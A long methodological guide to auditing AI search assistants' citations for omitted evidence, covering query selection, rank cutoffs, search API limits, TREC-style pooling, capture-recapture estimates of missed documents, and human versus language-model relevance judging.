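Every database described so far covers only studies that someone has made public. If a company ran a trial of its own standing desks, found no benefit and never wrote it up, searching six databases instead of one won't uncover the result. This gap affects adverse evidence most, because researchers and sponsors often have less reason to publish a disappointing result.

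Trial registries are the main way to check for unpublished trials. Researchers enter a planned trial in a public registry, ideally before the first participant joins, and describe the treatment, the number of participants and the outcomes they intend to measure. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, also publishes summary results for some trials. An auditor can search it for trials of standing desks, note which ones ended several years ago, and look for their registration numbers in PubMed and Google Scholar.

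Suppose this turns up three finished trials. One has a journal article, one has results only in the registry, and the third has no results anywhere. The auditor can count either of the first two as an omission if the assistant left it out, because its results are available. The third can't be an omission because it has no results to cite, but it belongs in the audit report as a warning that both the assistant and the reference set may give too favorable a picture.

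A registry can also reveal an unreported outcome. If the entry lists back pain as a planned measurement but the article reports only sitting time, a back pain result may exist without being public. Again, the assistant isn't at fault for leaving it out, though a careful answer could mention that the outcome was planned but not reported.

Registries mainly cover trials in people, so they are little help for laboratory experiments or software tests. A trial that nobody registered or published does not appear in either kind of source.

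### Correct citations that a scholarly database doesn't contain

If someone asks whether an employer has to provide a standing desk, the best source is probably a workplace-safety law or a regulator's guidance. Scopus has neither, so it would return papers on ergonomics, and the assistant's correct citation of the law would match nothing. An auditor who treated unmatched citations as unsupported would wrongly mark the answer as bad.

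The same thing happens with datasets and news reports. Suppose an assistant cites two trials, a government survey dataset, a law and a news report about a product recall. If the reference database contains the trials but none of the other sources, only 40% of the citations can match, even if all five are correct. Google Scholar would do slightly better on some legal questions because it includes court opinions, and OpenAlex has records for some datasets, but neither is a dependable source for current legislation or news.

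The auditor should therefore first sort the assistant's citations by type, then calculate the share that match using only the kinds of document the database is meant to contain. When the assistant cites a law, the auditor can open the official text and check that the cited section supports the answer and was in force on the date of the question.

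## How many queries and how many results: setting the reference's search effort

After an auditor picks a search engine or database, the verdict still depends on how many queries they run and how many results they keep. In the standing-desk audit, the auditor ran one query and kept ten results. The assistant may have run several queries and received many more pages.

### How much searching one question gets

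Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, measured this in chat histories donated by 613 users of four assistants. The histories include each assistant's queries and the results that came back. These are averages for prompts on which the assistant searched the web:

| Assistant | Queries per prompt | Results per query | Results per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
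| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 |

A top-ten reference is therefore less than a quarter as long as the list ChatGPT received for an average prompt.

Hard research questions get far more searches. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports a median of 14 search calls per question for GLM 5.1, the most accurate agent it tested, and 33 for gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate. The number also depends on the model's settings. In *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-based agents searched much more at high reasoning effort than at low, and generally more when the researchers made the documents worse.

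At the other extreme, an assistant sometimes doesn't search at all. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. An answer written without a search can still leave out important evidence, but the reference has no search effort to match, so the auditor should report such answers separately.

Researchers who compare agents often fix the search effort in advance. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) allowed each of its three research agents at most 15 tool calls per query. An auditor could give the reference retriever as many queries as the assistant used, if the logs record the number. The auditor should count queries rather than rounds of searching, because some agents send several queries at once. GLM 5.1 needed a third as many rounds as gpt-oss-120b, but their total queries differed only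 by a factor of 1.6.

Equal effort matters most when the auditor wants to compare two search systems or to argue that the assistant searched badly. It matters less for showing that the assistant left out relevant evidence. The reference set stands in for all the available evidence, which is a good reason to search harder than the assistant did. The auditor then has to record how much effort it took to find each omission, because missing a trial that ranks second for the user's own question is a worse failure than missing one that turned up on the twentieth query.

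More searching doesn't always produce better results. *SciExplore* (2026) found that systems that made more searches answered scientific questions more accurately. But on short-form questions in *SAGE*, Gemini 2.5 Flash made nearly twice as many web searches as GPT-5 and scored much lower. Both comparisons are between different models, so neither isolates the effect of the extra searches.

In Li and Zhao's experiment, keyword queries found the target paper far more often than pasted questions did, but the agents also searched more often with keywords. They ran about 7.5 searches per question with keywords and 3.6 with the pasted question, using the same model and corpus. An auditor who runs a single query should therefore expect a smaller gain from switching to keywords.

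### Four kinds of query and the bias in each

An auditor can take queries from four places. For the standing-desk question, they might look like this:

| Where the query comes from | Example |
|---|---|
| The user's words | Do standing desks reduce back pain? |
| The assistant's own searches | standing desk back pain benefits |
| A claim in the answer | standing desks reduce lower back pain in office workers |
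| A search for contrary evidence | standing desk trial no effect on back pain |

The user's own words are the easiest query to defend, because neither the auditor nor the AI company chose them. But they include the user's assumptions. Someone who asks why standing desks cure back pain will tend to get pages that explain the cure.

In a long conversation, the last message may also be useless as a search query by itself, as "What about people over 60?" would be. Amani and colleagues traced about 30% of the terms in the assistants' opening queries to the latest prompt and about 80% to the conversation history, with some terms appearing in both. An auditor who pastes in only the last message gives the reference retriever less information than the assistant had. It would be better to have someone who hasn't read the answer rewrite the conversation as one complete question.

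Reusing the assistant's own queries also reproduces their gaps. Kirsten and colleagues give an example from Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked about the main goals of the Make America Healthy Again Commission, it ran two searches that meant nearly the same thing, one for the commission's goals and one for its objectives. An auditor who reused both would have done twice the work without searching for criticism of those goals.

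Later queries can narrow the search further. Amani and colleagues found that assistants' queries became more specific with each round, adding dates, places and names, and reused more words from earlier results. If the first search brings up a manufacturer's study, the next queries may be about that manufacturer. *SciExplore* reports that AI agents often guess an answer and then search to verify it, and such queries presumably favor evidence for the guess.

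Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, show how one choice of topic can affect a whole report. They had two research agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 18 times each. In six of each agent's runs, the prompt asked for special attention to long-term resilience without saying how to judge it. In four of those six runs, the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 searched for credit ratings, cited pages that reported them, and used them to assess the companies. The agent built on GPT-5.6 Terra never mentioned credit ratings. All six of its resilience reports compared the companies' exposure to downturns in the economy and in advertising.

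An auditor who reused only the credit-rating queries would find plenty of pages about credit ratings, so the report would look thorough. But the reference set might contain nothing about how a recession affects advertising revenue, which may be what the user cared about. This small study covered one task on one day, and Sharma and Suchdev warn that their records don't show that the searches caused the conclusions. Still, the records illustrate why an auditor can't use an agent's queries to find out which topics it never searched for.

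Reusing the queries from a single run also makes the reference depend partly on chance. For both agents, two runs with the same prompt had only a little over 40% of their search words in common. Across all the runs, two reports by the Claude-based agent shared 5% of their cited sources on average, compared with 44% for the GPT-based agent.

Reusing the assistant's queries does help with the narrower question of why the assistant didn't cite a particular trial. If another engine returns that trial for the same queries, their wording can't explain the omission. The remaining explanations are the assistant's search engine and its choice of what to cite. The engine is a plausible cause, since Amani and colleagues found that Reddit and YouTube were the top domains in the results ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's.

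Queries written from the answer's claims work well for checking whether each claim is true. They work less well for finding omissions, because they repeat the answer's framing and can't lead to a subject the answer never mentions. They also make the number of reference searches depend on the number of claims. If one assistant makes four claims and another makes 20, the second gets five times as many searches, and the auditor will probably find more omissions for it even if it covered the evidence better.

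Queries for contrary evidence are the most direct way to find adverse sources, and an audit that runs none could easily miss them. But a search for "no effect" will return pages that dispute almost any finding, even a well-established one, so the auditor can't use these results to estimate the balance of evidence. If eight of ten results for "standing desk trial no effect on back pain" are negative, that is mostly because of how the query was worded. The auditor should judge the quality of each source and report separately any sources that only the contrary queries found.

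A query that names the kind of evidence but not the conclusion, such as "standing desk back pain randomised controlled trial", avoids part of this problem because it should match positive and negative trials about equally well. For the standing-desk audit, a sensible set would be the user's question, two or three neutral queries of this kind, and one or two contrary ones. The auditor should write the neutral queries before reading the assistant's answer, and should record which query found each document.

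### How much the wording changes the results

*Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024), a review of how researchers test search systems, cites user studies that found more than fifty different queries for a single information need. It also cites an experiment in which the choice of query affected measured search quality substantially more than the topic or the ranking model did. If that holds for audits, an auditor would gain more from trying several queries than from spending weeks choosing between BM25 and a dense retriever.

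Even trivial edits to a query change the results a little, as the cosmetic edits to Google queries showed. Changes that reflect who is asking matter more. *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM* (2025) had a language model rewrite queries as people with different profiles might word them. The profile had a large effect on the search systems' scores but only a moderate effect on their ranking. By analogy, an auditor who runs the same queries for several assistants can probably trust the assistants' order more than the number of omissions counted for each one. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment ranked search systems rather than assistants.

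A language model can help produce the variants. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* reports that models can imitate people's query variants to a limited extent, and that the two kinds of variant retrieve similar documents overall. But Sinha and colleagues cite a study of searches at the National Library of the Netherlands, in which real users' queries contained far more names of people, places and organizations than simulated ones. The variants for the standing-desk question should therefore include some with brand names, because real shoppers use them.

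No fixed number of queries is always enough. One practical rule is to keep searching until new queries stop finding new relevant documents. Suppose the first query finds six relevant documents, the second adds three, the third adds one and the fourth adds none. The auditor could reasonably stop there, provided the four queries differ in substance. Four rewordings of "standing desk benefits" would also quickly stop finding new documents, but they would miss the adverse trials.

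### What a cutoff at rank 10 removes

Suppose the retriever places a second trial that found no benefit from standing desks at rank 11. The auditor's program keeps only the first ten results, so nobody reads or labels the trial. If the assistant left it out, the audit records no omission. If the assistant cited it, the audit counts the citation as outside the reference, just as it would if the retriever had never found the trial.

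Whether the list includes the trial can depend on when the auditor merges duplicates. If two of the first ten addresses lead to the same page and the auditor merges duplicates before cutting the list, the trial moves up to rank 10 and may count as an omission. If the auditor cuts first, the trial stays out and the list has only nine documents. With several queries, the auditor also has to say whether k applies to each query or to the merged list, because five queries cut at ten results each can produce anywhere from 10 to 50 distinct documents.

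The table extends the invented standing-desk audit. Three of the assistant's five citations were in the top ten. Suppose the other two are at ranks 24 and 70, and the auditor labels every uncited result down to rank 100.

| Depth cutoff | Citations found in the reference | Jaccard similarity | Uncited results to label | Relevant omissions | Adverse omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0.25 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
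| k = 30 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 0.13 | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| k = 100 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0.05 | 95 | 15 | 4 |

The assistant's answer is the same in every row. As k rises, its citations score better on one measure, because a longer list is more likely to contain them. They score worse on Jaccard similarity, because the reference gains many documents that the assistant had no room to cite. The number of omissions grows fivefold. With k = 100, a supporter of the assistant could accurately report that the reference search confirmed every citation, and a critic could just as accurately report that the overlap was only 5%.

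A cutoff can also be smaller than the number of sources the assistant cites. In Sharma and Suchdev's experiment, the Claude-based agent cited 35 sources per report on average, and the GPT-based agent cited seven. A top-ten reference can include at most ten of those 35 sources (29%), but it could include all seven of the GPT-based agent's. An auditor who reports the share of citations found in the reference should therefore set k to at least the length of the longest citation list.

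Searching deeper finds more evidence, as the recall figures for BrowseComp-Plus and Pi-Serini showed, but someone has to label the extra documents. In the standing-desk example, increasing k from 10 to 100 means labelling 88 more documents to find 12 more omissions, three of them adverse.

### Google's AI Overviews and its top hundred results

Kirsten and colleagues give the most detailed figures on depth. They compared six systems: Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of GPT-4o with search, and Perplexity's Sonar. Their 4,706 queries came from Bing searches, chatbot conversations, political topics, US executive orders, science, shopping and one week's trending searches. They collected the first 100 ordinary search results so they could check each AI system's sources against those results at many depths. They compared the systems only on queries where Google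 showed an AI Overview.

The earlier domain figures, 53% outside the top ten and 27% outside the top hundred, understate the problem for an auditor who matches exact pages. Fewer than half of the links in AI Overviews were in the top ten, and fewer than 60% were in the top hundred. Links from Gemini and GPT-4o matched even less often. The auditor would have to look for links outside the top hundred with different queries or a different engine.

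The right depth also depends on the subject. The Decoder's *AI chatbots use different sources than Google search* describes a chart from an earlier version of the study. In that chart, about 55% of the links in AI Overviews on political topics came from the top ten results, while up to 60% of those on product and science questions came from outside the top hundred. A cutoff of ten would make AI Overviews look much more conventional on politics than on science, and an average over all topics would hide the difference.

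Kirsten and colleagues repeated their searches about two months later. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets of links was 45% for ordinary search and 18% for AI Overviews. For two lists of ten, 45% means about six pages appear in both. The range of concepts each system covered hardly changed, so many of the new pages presumably said much the same as the old ones. But four of the ten documents in an audit's reference set could be different by the time the company checks it. If the auditor saves results well below the cutoff, they can tell whether a missing page slipped from 8th to 14th place or disappeared.

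### How deep an auditor can still search

Collecting Google's top 100 results has become harder since Kirsten and colleagues did it. For years, adding "num=100" to a Google search address produced 100 results on one page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Dropping 100 Search Results Parameter* reports that in September 2025 this became unreliable and then stopped working. A search consultant saw a page with 99 results in October 2026, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Bringing Back 100 Search Results Parameter?* reports that attempts in several browsers failed to reproduce it. An auditor should plan on ten results per request.

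The official routes have limits of their own:

| Route | Results per request | Most results per query | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Search JSON API | 10 | 100 | existing customers, until January 1, 2027 |
| Search Researcher Result API | one results page | not stated | researchers approved by Google |
| Web Search Service API | 20 | not stated | companies with a partner agreement |
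| Google Scholar | 10 | 1,000 | anyone, but no bulk access |

According to *Method*, Google's technical reference for the Custom Search JSON API's search request, asking for results beyond the first 100 produces an error, even when more documents match the query.

The Search Researcher Result API gives approved researchers nearly the same page that a signed-out user would see. According to Google's *Get started with Search Researcher Result (SRR) API*, each project can send up to 1,000 requests a day. At ten results per page, a project can collect the top ten for 1,000 queries or the top hundred for 100 queries each day. Collecting the top ten for all 4,706 of Kirsten and colleagues' queries would take five days, but collecting the top hundred would take 48 days, during which the results would keep changing.

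Search Engine Journal's *Google Documents Partner-Only API For Full-Web Search Results* describes the Web Search Service API, whose documentation Google updated in September 2026. The API returns up to 20 results per request and a token for requesting more, so fetching the top 100 results takes five requests. The documentation doesn't explain how to become a partner or what the service costs.

Companies that copy Google's results have had particular trouble with the lower ranks. Google now replaces each result's real address with a redirect, and in late October 2026 it began limiting how fast anyone can follow the redirects from one results page. After the first five or six links, each one can take longer to open. Search Engine Journal's *SERP Data Providers Say Google Is Throttling Goto Result Links* reports that Serper's first fix supplied real addresses for only the top three results and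 redirects for the next seven. An auditor who matched such a list by exact URL would have found no match below rank 3, whatever the assistant had cited. Serper restored the real addresses on October 31 with a method it called "likely temporary".

Some copied results pages have been wrong altogether. The tracking company Nozzle found swapped results in 8% of the pages it collected, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now*. Before calculating any overlap, the auditor should check that every address leads to a real page and run a few of the searches by hand.

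Google Scholar shows at most 1,000 results for any query, and its *Search Help* suggests trying a different query to get more. Most audits need far fewer, and the practical difficulty is the number of requests. A full list takes 100 requests at ten results each, as *PoP 8 new features (10)* (2022) explains for Publish or Perish, a program for collecting citation data. Google Scholar also blocks an address that sends too many requests, sometimes for a day or two. An auditor can get around the limit of 1,000 by splitting a broad query by year of publication, but should then record the rank within each year, because the separate lists have no common order.

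### When ten results are enough

An AI company might reply that this depth is irrelevant because nobody reads the 70th result. Kirsten and colleagues cite studies that support this, finding that people rarely look past the first ten results and often not past the first three. If the auditor wants to know whether someone who asked an assistant saw less than they would have on Google, k = 10 is the right cutoff, because that person wouldn't have seen a trial at rank 40 anyway. A cutoff of k = 3 may be more realistic.

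Even ten results can be informative. Kirsten and colleagues found that the first five ordinary results usually covered most of the concepts they had identified for a question. In a separate test with 209 yes-or-no questions, they labelled each of the top ten results as affirmative, negative or mixed. All ten had the same label for only 16% of the questions, so a reference of ten results will often contain some disagreement with a one-sided answer. Disagreement is probably less common than this for ordinary questions, because the researchers picked ones that a model found hard to decide, and the "mixed" label also covered text that took no position.

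But an audit based on what users see has to imitate a user in other ways too. It should run a single query, in the user's own words and language and from the user's country. Labelling whole pages would overstate what the user read, since many people read only the titles and snippets. An auditor who runs ten expert queries and keeps the top ten results for each can't describe them as what an ordinary person would have found.

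The reply also fails if the audit is meant to measure what the assistant could have found. People use an assistant partly so that they don't have to read 40 results themselves. ChatGPT received 43 results for the average prompt that led to a search, so it could well have found a trial at rank 15, even if the user would never have scrolled that far. Coverage of concepts is also a weak defense, because the first five results may all discuss whether standing desks help with back pain and still leave out the largest trial.

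### Reporting a range of depths

Because no single cutoff suits both questions, the auditor should save as many results per query as is practical and calculate the scores at several values of k, such as 10, 30 and 100. This takes little extra work once the documents are labeled. The auditor should choose one of these values as the main one before looking at the assistant's citations, with a reason that fits the audit's question. The scores at the other values show whether the verdict depends on that choice.

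Bands of ranks are often clearer than cumulative scores. The chart described by The Decoder divides the links in AI Overviews into those found at ranks 1–10, 11–30, 31–50 and 51–100, and those not found at all. In the standing-desk example, three of the assistant's five citations are at ranks 1–10, one is at 11–30 and one is at 51–100. The bands show that most of the matches are near the top, which the cumulative figure of 100% at k = 100 does not show.

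If there are too many documents to label, the auditor can label everything down to rank 30 and a random sample below that. In the example, 69 uncited results are at ranks 31–100. Labelling a random third of them (23) would turn up about two relevant documents on average, which suggests six or seven in total. With such a small sample, the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. Sampling is also a poor way to look for adverse evidence, because it has a two-in-three chance of missing a single important trial. A contrary query that brings such trials nearer to the top is a better use of the same reading time.

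For each omission, the report should give the query that found it and its best rank. An omission ranked second for the user's own question is very different from one ranked 64th for the third contrary query, but each adds one to a plain count of omissions. The auditor should also check whether the order of the assistants changes with depth. If one assistant has fewer relevant omissions at k = 10 and another has fewer at k = 100, the audit hasn't shown that either is better in general, and the report should give both results.

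## Pooling several retrievers and estimating what all of them missed

A single retriever can miss documents no matter how many of its results an auditor keeps. A second source often finds some of them, as the three search APIs and the combined medical databases showed. Researchers who test search systems have the same problem, and their standard solution is *pooling*. They merge the top results of several different systems into one list, the *pool*, and judge every document on it.

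### How TREC builds a pool

Pooling became standard through the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run since the early 1990s. Research teams search the same documents for the same questions and submit ranked lists. The organisers choose some of these lists, combine the results from each down to a cutoff rank, and remove duplicates to form the pool. A person then labels every document in the pool as relevant or irrelevant. Documents outside the pool are called *unjudged documents*, and most scoring methods count them as irrelevant.

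The 1999 TREC-8 collection has about 525,000 news articles and government documents and 50 questions. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) reports that the organisers merged the top 100 results from each of 71 lists for each question. The lists shared so many results that each question had about 1,740 documents to judge on average, instead of the 7,100 there would have been without overlap. Assessors judged 86,830 documents in total and found 4,728 relevant ones.

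Counting everything outside the pool as irrelevant is reasonable when the pool is deep and the systems differ, but many pools are shallower. TREC-COVID, a series of tests on coronavirus papers in 2020, had only weeks between rounds. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (Roberts, Alam and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the first round the organisers pooled only the top seven results from each chosen list. It also notes that nobody can tell how shallow is too shallow without judging more documents.

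### Unusual sources that nobody has judged

Pooling can penalise a system, including an assistant, for finding good documents that the other systems missed. In the standing-desk audit, the reference retriever returned six relevant documents. The assistant cited three of them, plus two relevant documents that the retriever missed. The table compares the audit's results when the auditor labels only the retriever's documents and when the auditor also labels the assistant's other two citations.

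| | Two extra citations unjudged | Two extra citations judged |
|---|---|---|
| Known relevant documents | 6 | 8 |
| Assistant's citations that count as relevant | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Relevant documents the assistant cited | 3 of 6 | 5 of 8 |
| Relevant documents the retriever found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 8 |

The retriever and the assistant each found something the other missed. But when the two citations are left unjudged, the retriever looks perfect and the assistant seems to have cited two bad sources.

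The retrieval benchmark *BEIR* (2021) measured this effect on the TREC-COVID collection. It counted how many of each system's top ten results nobody had judged. Annotators then labelled 980 of these unjudged question-document pairs without knowing which system had found each document, and *BEIR* recalculated the scores. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top.

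| Retriever | Top-ten results unjudged | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| ANCE (dense) | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B (dense) | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |

ANCE went from level with BM25 to well ahead of it, although neither system had changed. Many different teams had contributed to the TREC-COVID pools, so variety alone didn't prevent the problem. Benham, Moffat and Culpepper (2020) describe a similar case in *RMITB at TREC COVID 2020*. The organisers left one of their lists out of the first-round pool, and with the judgments from later rounds, that list would have placed 35 positions higher on one measure.

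Judging more documents doesn't always change which retriever ranks first. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval* (2024) added the missing relevance labels to a collection of arguments on debate questions. Dense retrievers' scores rose the most, but BM25 still scored highest. When a cited document is unjudged, that is therefore a reason to check it before scoring the citation, and some of an assistant's unusual citations will turn out to be bad.

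The remedy is to add all the audited assistants' citations to the pool before judging starts. If the auditor adds another assistant later, its new citations must be judged too. The auditor must then recalculate recall for all the assistants, because each new relevant document increases the number that the others could have cited.

### Leaving out one family of retrievers at a time

A *leave-one-out test* shows how much a pool depends on any one retriever. The tester treats as irrelevant the documents that only that retriever found, then checks how far the retriever's score falls.

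*Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 11 retrieval systems: five dense, five combining dense retrieval with BM25, and one using BM25 alone. It pooled the top 100 results of each system, had GPT-4.1 judge every document, and then left out each of six families in turn (the five embedding models and BM25). A swap in the table means two systems changed places in the ranking.

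| Dataset | Subject | Ranking swaps | Largest loss in nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | coronavirus papers | 10 | 0.055 |
| FiQA | financial questions | 8 | 0.033 |
| FinRAGBench-V | financial documents with tables and figures | 1 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | general questions answered from Wikipedia | 0 | 0.008 |

Judging the left-out family's documents removed all 19 swaps, which is almost true by definition because the researchers treated the full pool's ranking as correct. The size of the penalties is more informative. A retriever's score can drop by 0.055 on coronavirus papers because nobody judged the documents that only it found, but missing judgments barely affect scores on Natural Questions.

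Nelson and colleagues suggest that the families overlapped more on Natural Questions. But the share of repeated documents was almost the same on all four datasets, between 65% and 67%, so any extra overlap would have to be among the relevant documents. An auditor can't predict the penalty from the total overlap and has to run the test on the audit's own questions.

An assistant with its own search index is in a similar position to the left-out family, but its penalty could be larger because these 11 systems all searched the same corpus.

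The order in which systems are added to the pool has little effect on their ranking. For any one question, new judgments change every system's nDCG by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking by average nDCG over many questions can change, but in tests of 500 random orders per dataset, the only systems that changed places had almost identical scores. An auditor can therefore start with two or three retrievers and add more later.

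### How well an old pool scores new systems

Voorhees and colleagues tested whether the TREC-8 pool from 1999 could fairly score neural retrievers, which didn't exist when assessors judged its documents. They ran a dense retriever, a neural reranker, a lexical system with learned word weights, and two versions of BM25. They combined the top 50 results from each of these five with results from 52 old lists that had never contributed to the pool, and TREC assessors judged the 3,842 documents that weren't in the original pool.

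Only 158 of them, about 4%, were relevant. The researchers ranked all 134 lists using the old judgments, then again with the new ones added. The agreement between the two rankings was above 0.99, where 1 means an identical order.

The pools were very different from those in *BEIR*, which may explain why the results look opposite. Voorhees and colleagues credit TREC-8's reliability to its deep pool and its varied, effective systems. An audit that pools ten results from each of three retrievers has neither that depth nor that variety. The new dense retriever also ranked only 96th of 134 on this collection, and a better one might have found more relevant documents. The researchers think it unlikely that any system could find enough new relevant documents to change the conclusion, but acknowledge that only judging the whole collection would prove it.

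The averages also hide large changes on single questions, so an auditor who judges one answer to one question can't rely on them. On one question with 28 known relevant documents, the assessors found four more, and the neural reranker's list rose 53 places.

Much of the original pool's quality came from human effort. Thirteen of the original lists came from searches in which someone had intervened, sometimes by rewording queries and reading results along the way. Some of these lists went into the pool, where they supplied 1,131 relevant documents that no pooled automatic list had found. When Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents, the neural systems and the other unpooled automatic lists recovered fewer than 100 of them.

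Losing about a fifth of the known relevant documents hardly changed the ranking of systems, which is reassuring for an audit that only ranks assistants. But an audit that lists omitted documents can't include any that the pool lacks, so an auditor should spend some time searching by hand and add the results.

If a deep pool is too large to judge, the auditor can judge a random sample and weight the results, so that a document with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times if it is drawn. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues, 2016) proves that such estimates have no systematic error as long as every document that could affect the score has some chance of selection. By choosing those chances well, its method generally needed at most half as many judgments as earlier sampling methods. However, as with sampling low-ranked results,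 the sample may leave out a single decisive trial.

### Estimating the documents that no retriever found

The overlap between two retrievers' results also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same method, called *capture-recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose retriever A finds 40 relevant documents, retriever B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. B found 20 of A's 40, or half. If B finds half of all relevant documents, and that half is 30, then about 60 exist:

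N ≈ N_A × N_B / N_AB = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two retrievers together found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different documents, so about 10 remain unseen.

This formula gives no margin of error and can mislead when the numbers are small. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derive a better estimate of the number missed, X, and its standard deviation, σ:

X = (N_A − N_AB + 1) × (N_B − N_AB + 1) / N_AB

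σ² = X × (N_A + 1) × (N_B + 1) / (N_AB × (N_AB − 1))

For the example, this gives 11.6 missed documents with a standard deviation of 6.2. The true number could easily be 5 or 20, even if all the assumptions hold.

A single question usually has too few documents for this to work. In the standing-desk audit, the assistant found five relevant documents and the retriever found six, with three in common. The formulas give an estimate of four missed documents with a standard deviation of more than five, which is almost useless to the auditor.

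Duplicates can also distort the estimate. If the auditor fails to match four of the 20 shared documents, perhaps because A returned the preprints and B returned the journal versions, the simple formula gives 40 × 30 / 16 = 75 documents instead of 60. The auditor should therefore treat all versions of a work as one document when counting.

The method also assumes that every relevant document is equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. Both assumptions tend to fail for retrievers. Suppose there are 100 relevant documents, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Each retriever finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones.

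| | Easy documents | Hard documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exist | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by B | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 32 | 34 |

The simple formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 documents in total. The retrievers together found 66, so the auditor would expect about eight more, but 34 are missing. Both retrievers are more likely to find the easy documents, so their lists overlap heavily, and a larger overlap lowers the formula's estimate.

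Real retrievers share many biases. BM25 and many dense models favor short pages that repeat the query's words, while Google and Google Scholar favor pages that others link to or cite. A little-cited trial with an unusual title is hard for all of them to find, and if it isn't in any of their indexes, the overlap between their results can't reveal it.

Two retrievers can also differ too much. A medical database and a legal database may share only one relevant document, and the formula then gives a huge total. With two good general retrievers, though, the estimate seems more likely to be too low. Webster and Kemp argue that a lower bound is still better than no estimate, so an auditor could report "probably at least 12 more" and name the two retrievers.

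With only two sources, the auditor can't test whether the searches are independent. This weakness is common in capture-recapture studies. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviewed nine that checked a hospital database for missing cases, and eight of them compared the database with only one other source.

Three or more retrievers allow a different estimate, which *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses to decide when people screening documents can stop. It depends on how many documents only one searcher found (f1) and how many exactly two found (f2). A common version for t retrievers is

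X ≈ (t − 1)/t × f1² / (2 × f2)

If a pool of four retrievers has 20 relevant documents that appear on only one list and 10 that appear on exactly two, the estimate is 3/4 × 400/20 = 15 missed documents. Many documents on only one list suggest that a fifth retriever would find more. This version allows for some documents being harder to find than others, but it then gives only a minimum.

An auditor can use these estimates to describe how complete the reference set is, but can't add them to the count of omissions, because they don't identify the missing documents or show whether those documents contradict the assistant's answer.

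### People and language models as assessors

Every figure so far depends on someone labelling documents correctly. TREC-COVID recruited 17 professional indexers of medical papers, 10 medical students, and 40 other people with medical or biomedical training to label each article as relevant, partially relevant or not relevant. The organisers assumed one person could judge 50 articles an hour. At that speed, the final collection's 69,318 judgments would take about 1,390 hours. Nelson and colleagues, by contrast, paid about $800 for 766,350 judgments from GPT-4.1 on a collection of news articles.

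The definition of "relevant" matters as much as who applies it. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that grades a passage by how many parts of a question it covers, with a 2 for one part and a 4 for four or more. This suits the track's broad questions, but in an audit it would rank a health website's general page on standing desks above a trial that settles the one point about back pain.

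TREC assessors don't know which system found a document, so they can't favor one system over another. An auditor can hide the source in the same way by shuffling the assistants' citations together with the retrievers' results and removing tracking codes that identify an assistant from the URLs. The assessor shouldn't see the assistant's answer either. To label stance, the assessor can compare each document with a neutral statement such as "standing desks reduce back pain", and the auditor can work out afterwards which documents count against the answer.

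The best argument for model judges is that they usually rank systems much as people do. When Nelson and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's rankings with those from human labels, the correlation for nDCG@10 was at least 0.91 on three datasets and 0.69 on TREC-COVID, where the human assessors were specialists. Models can also fill gaps in human judgments. In *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation*, Upadhyay, Kamalloo and Lin (2024) simulated collections that kept only 10% of their judgments, then had a model supply the rest. With GPT-3.5, the correlation with the full human judgments averaged 0.92.

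Individual labels are much less reliable. At TREC 2025, agreement between the best automatic judges and human assessors was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels had five grades, so some of the disagreement may be between neighbouring grades. But even on the simpler choice between relevant and irrelevant, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on only 84% to 92% of documents in the tests by Nelson and colleagues.

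Errors like these partly cancel out when a researcher averages over many questions to rank search systems. When Nelson and colleagues had both models judge the whole TREC-COVID pool, the models disagreed on 27% of the labels but produced similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.89. An omission audit benefits less from this, because each wrong label can add a false omission or hide a real one.

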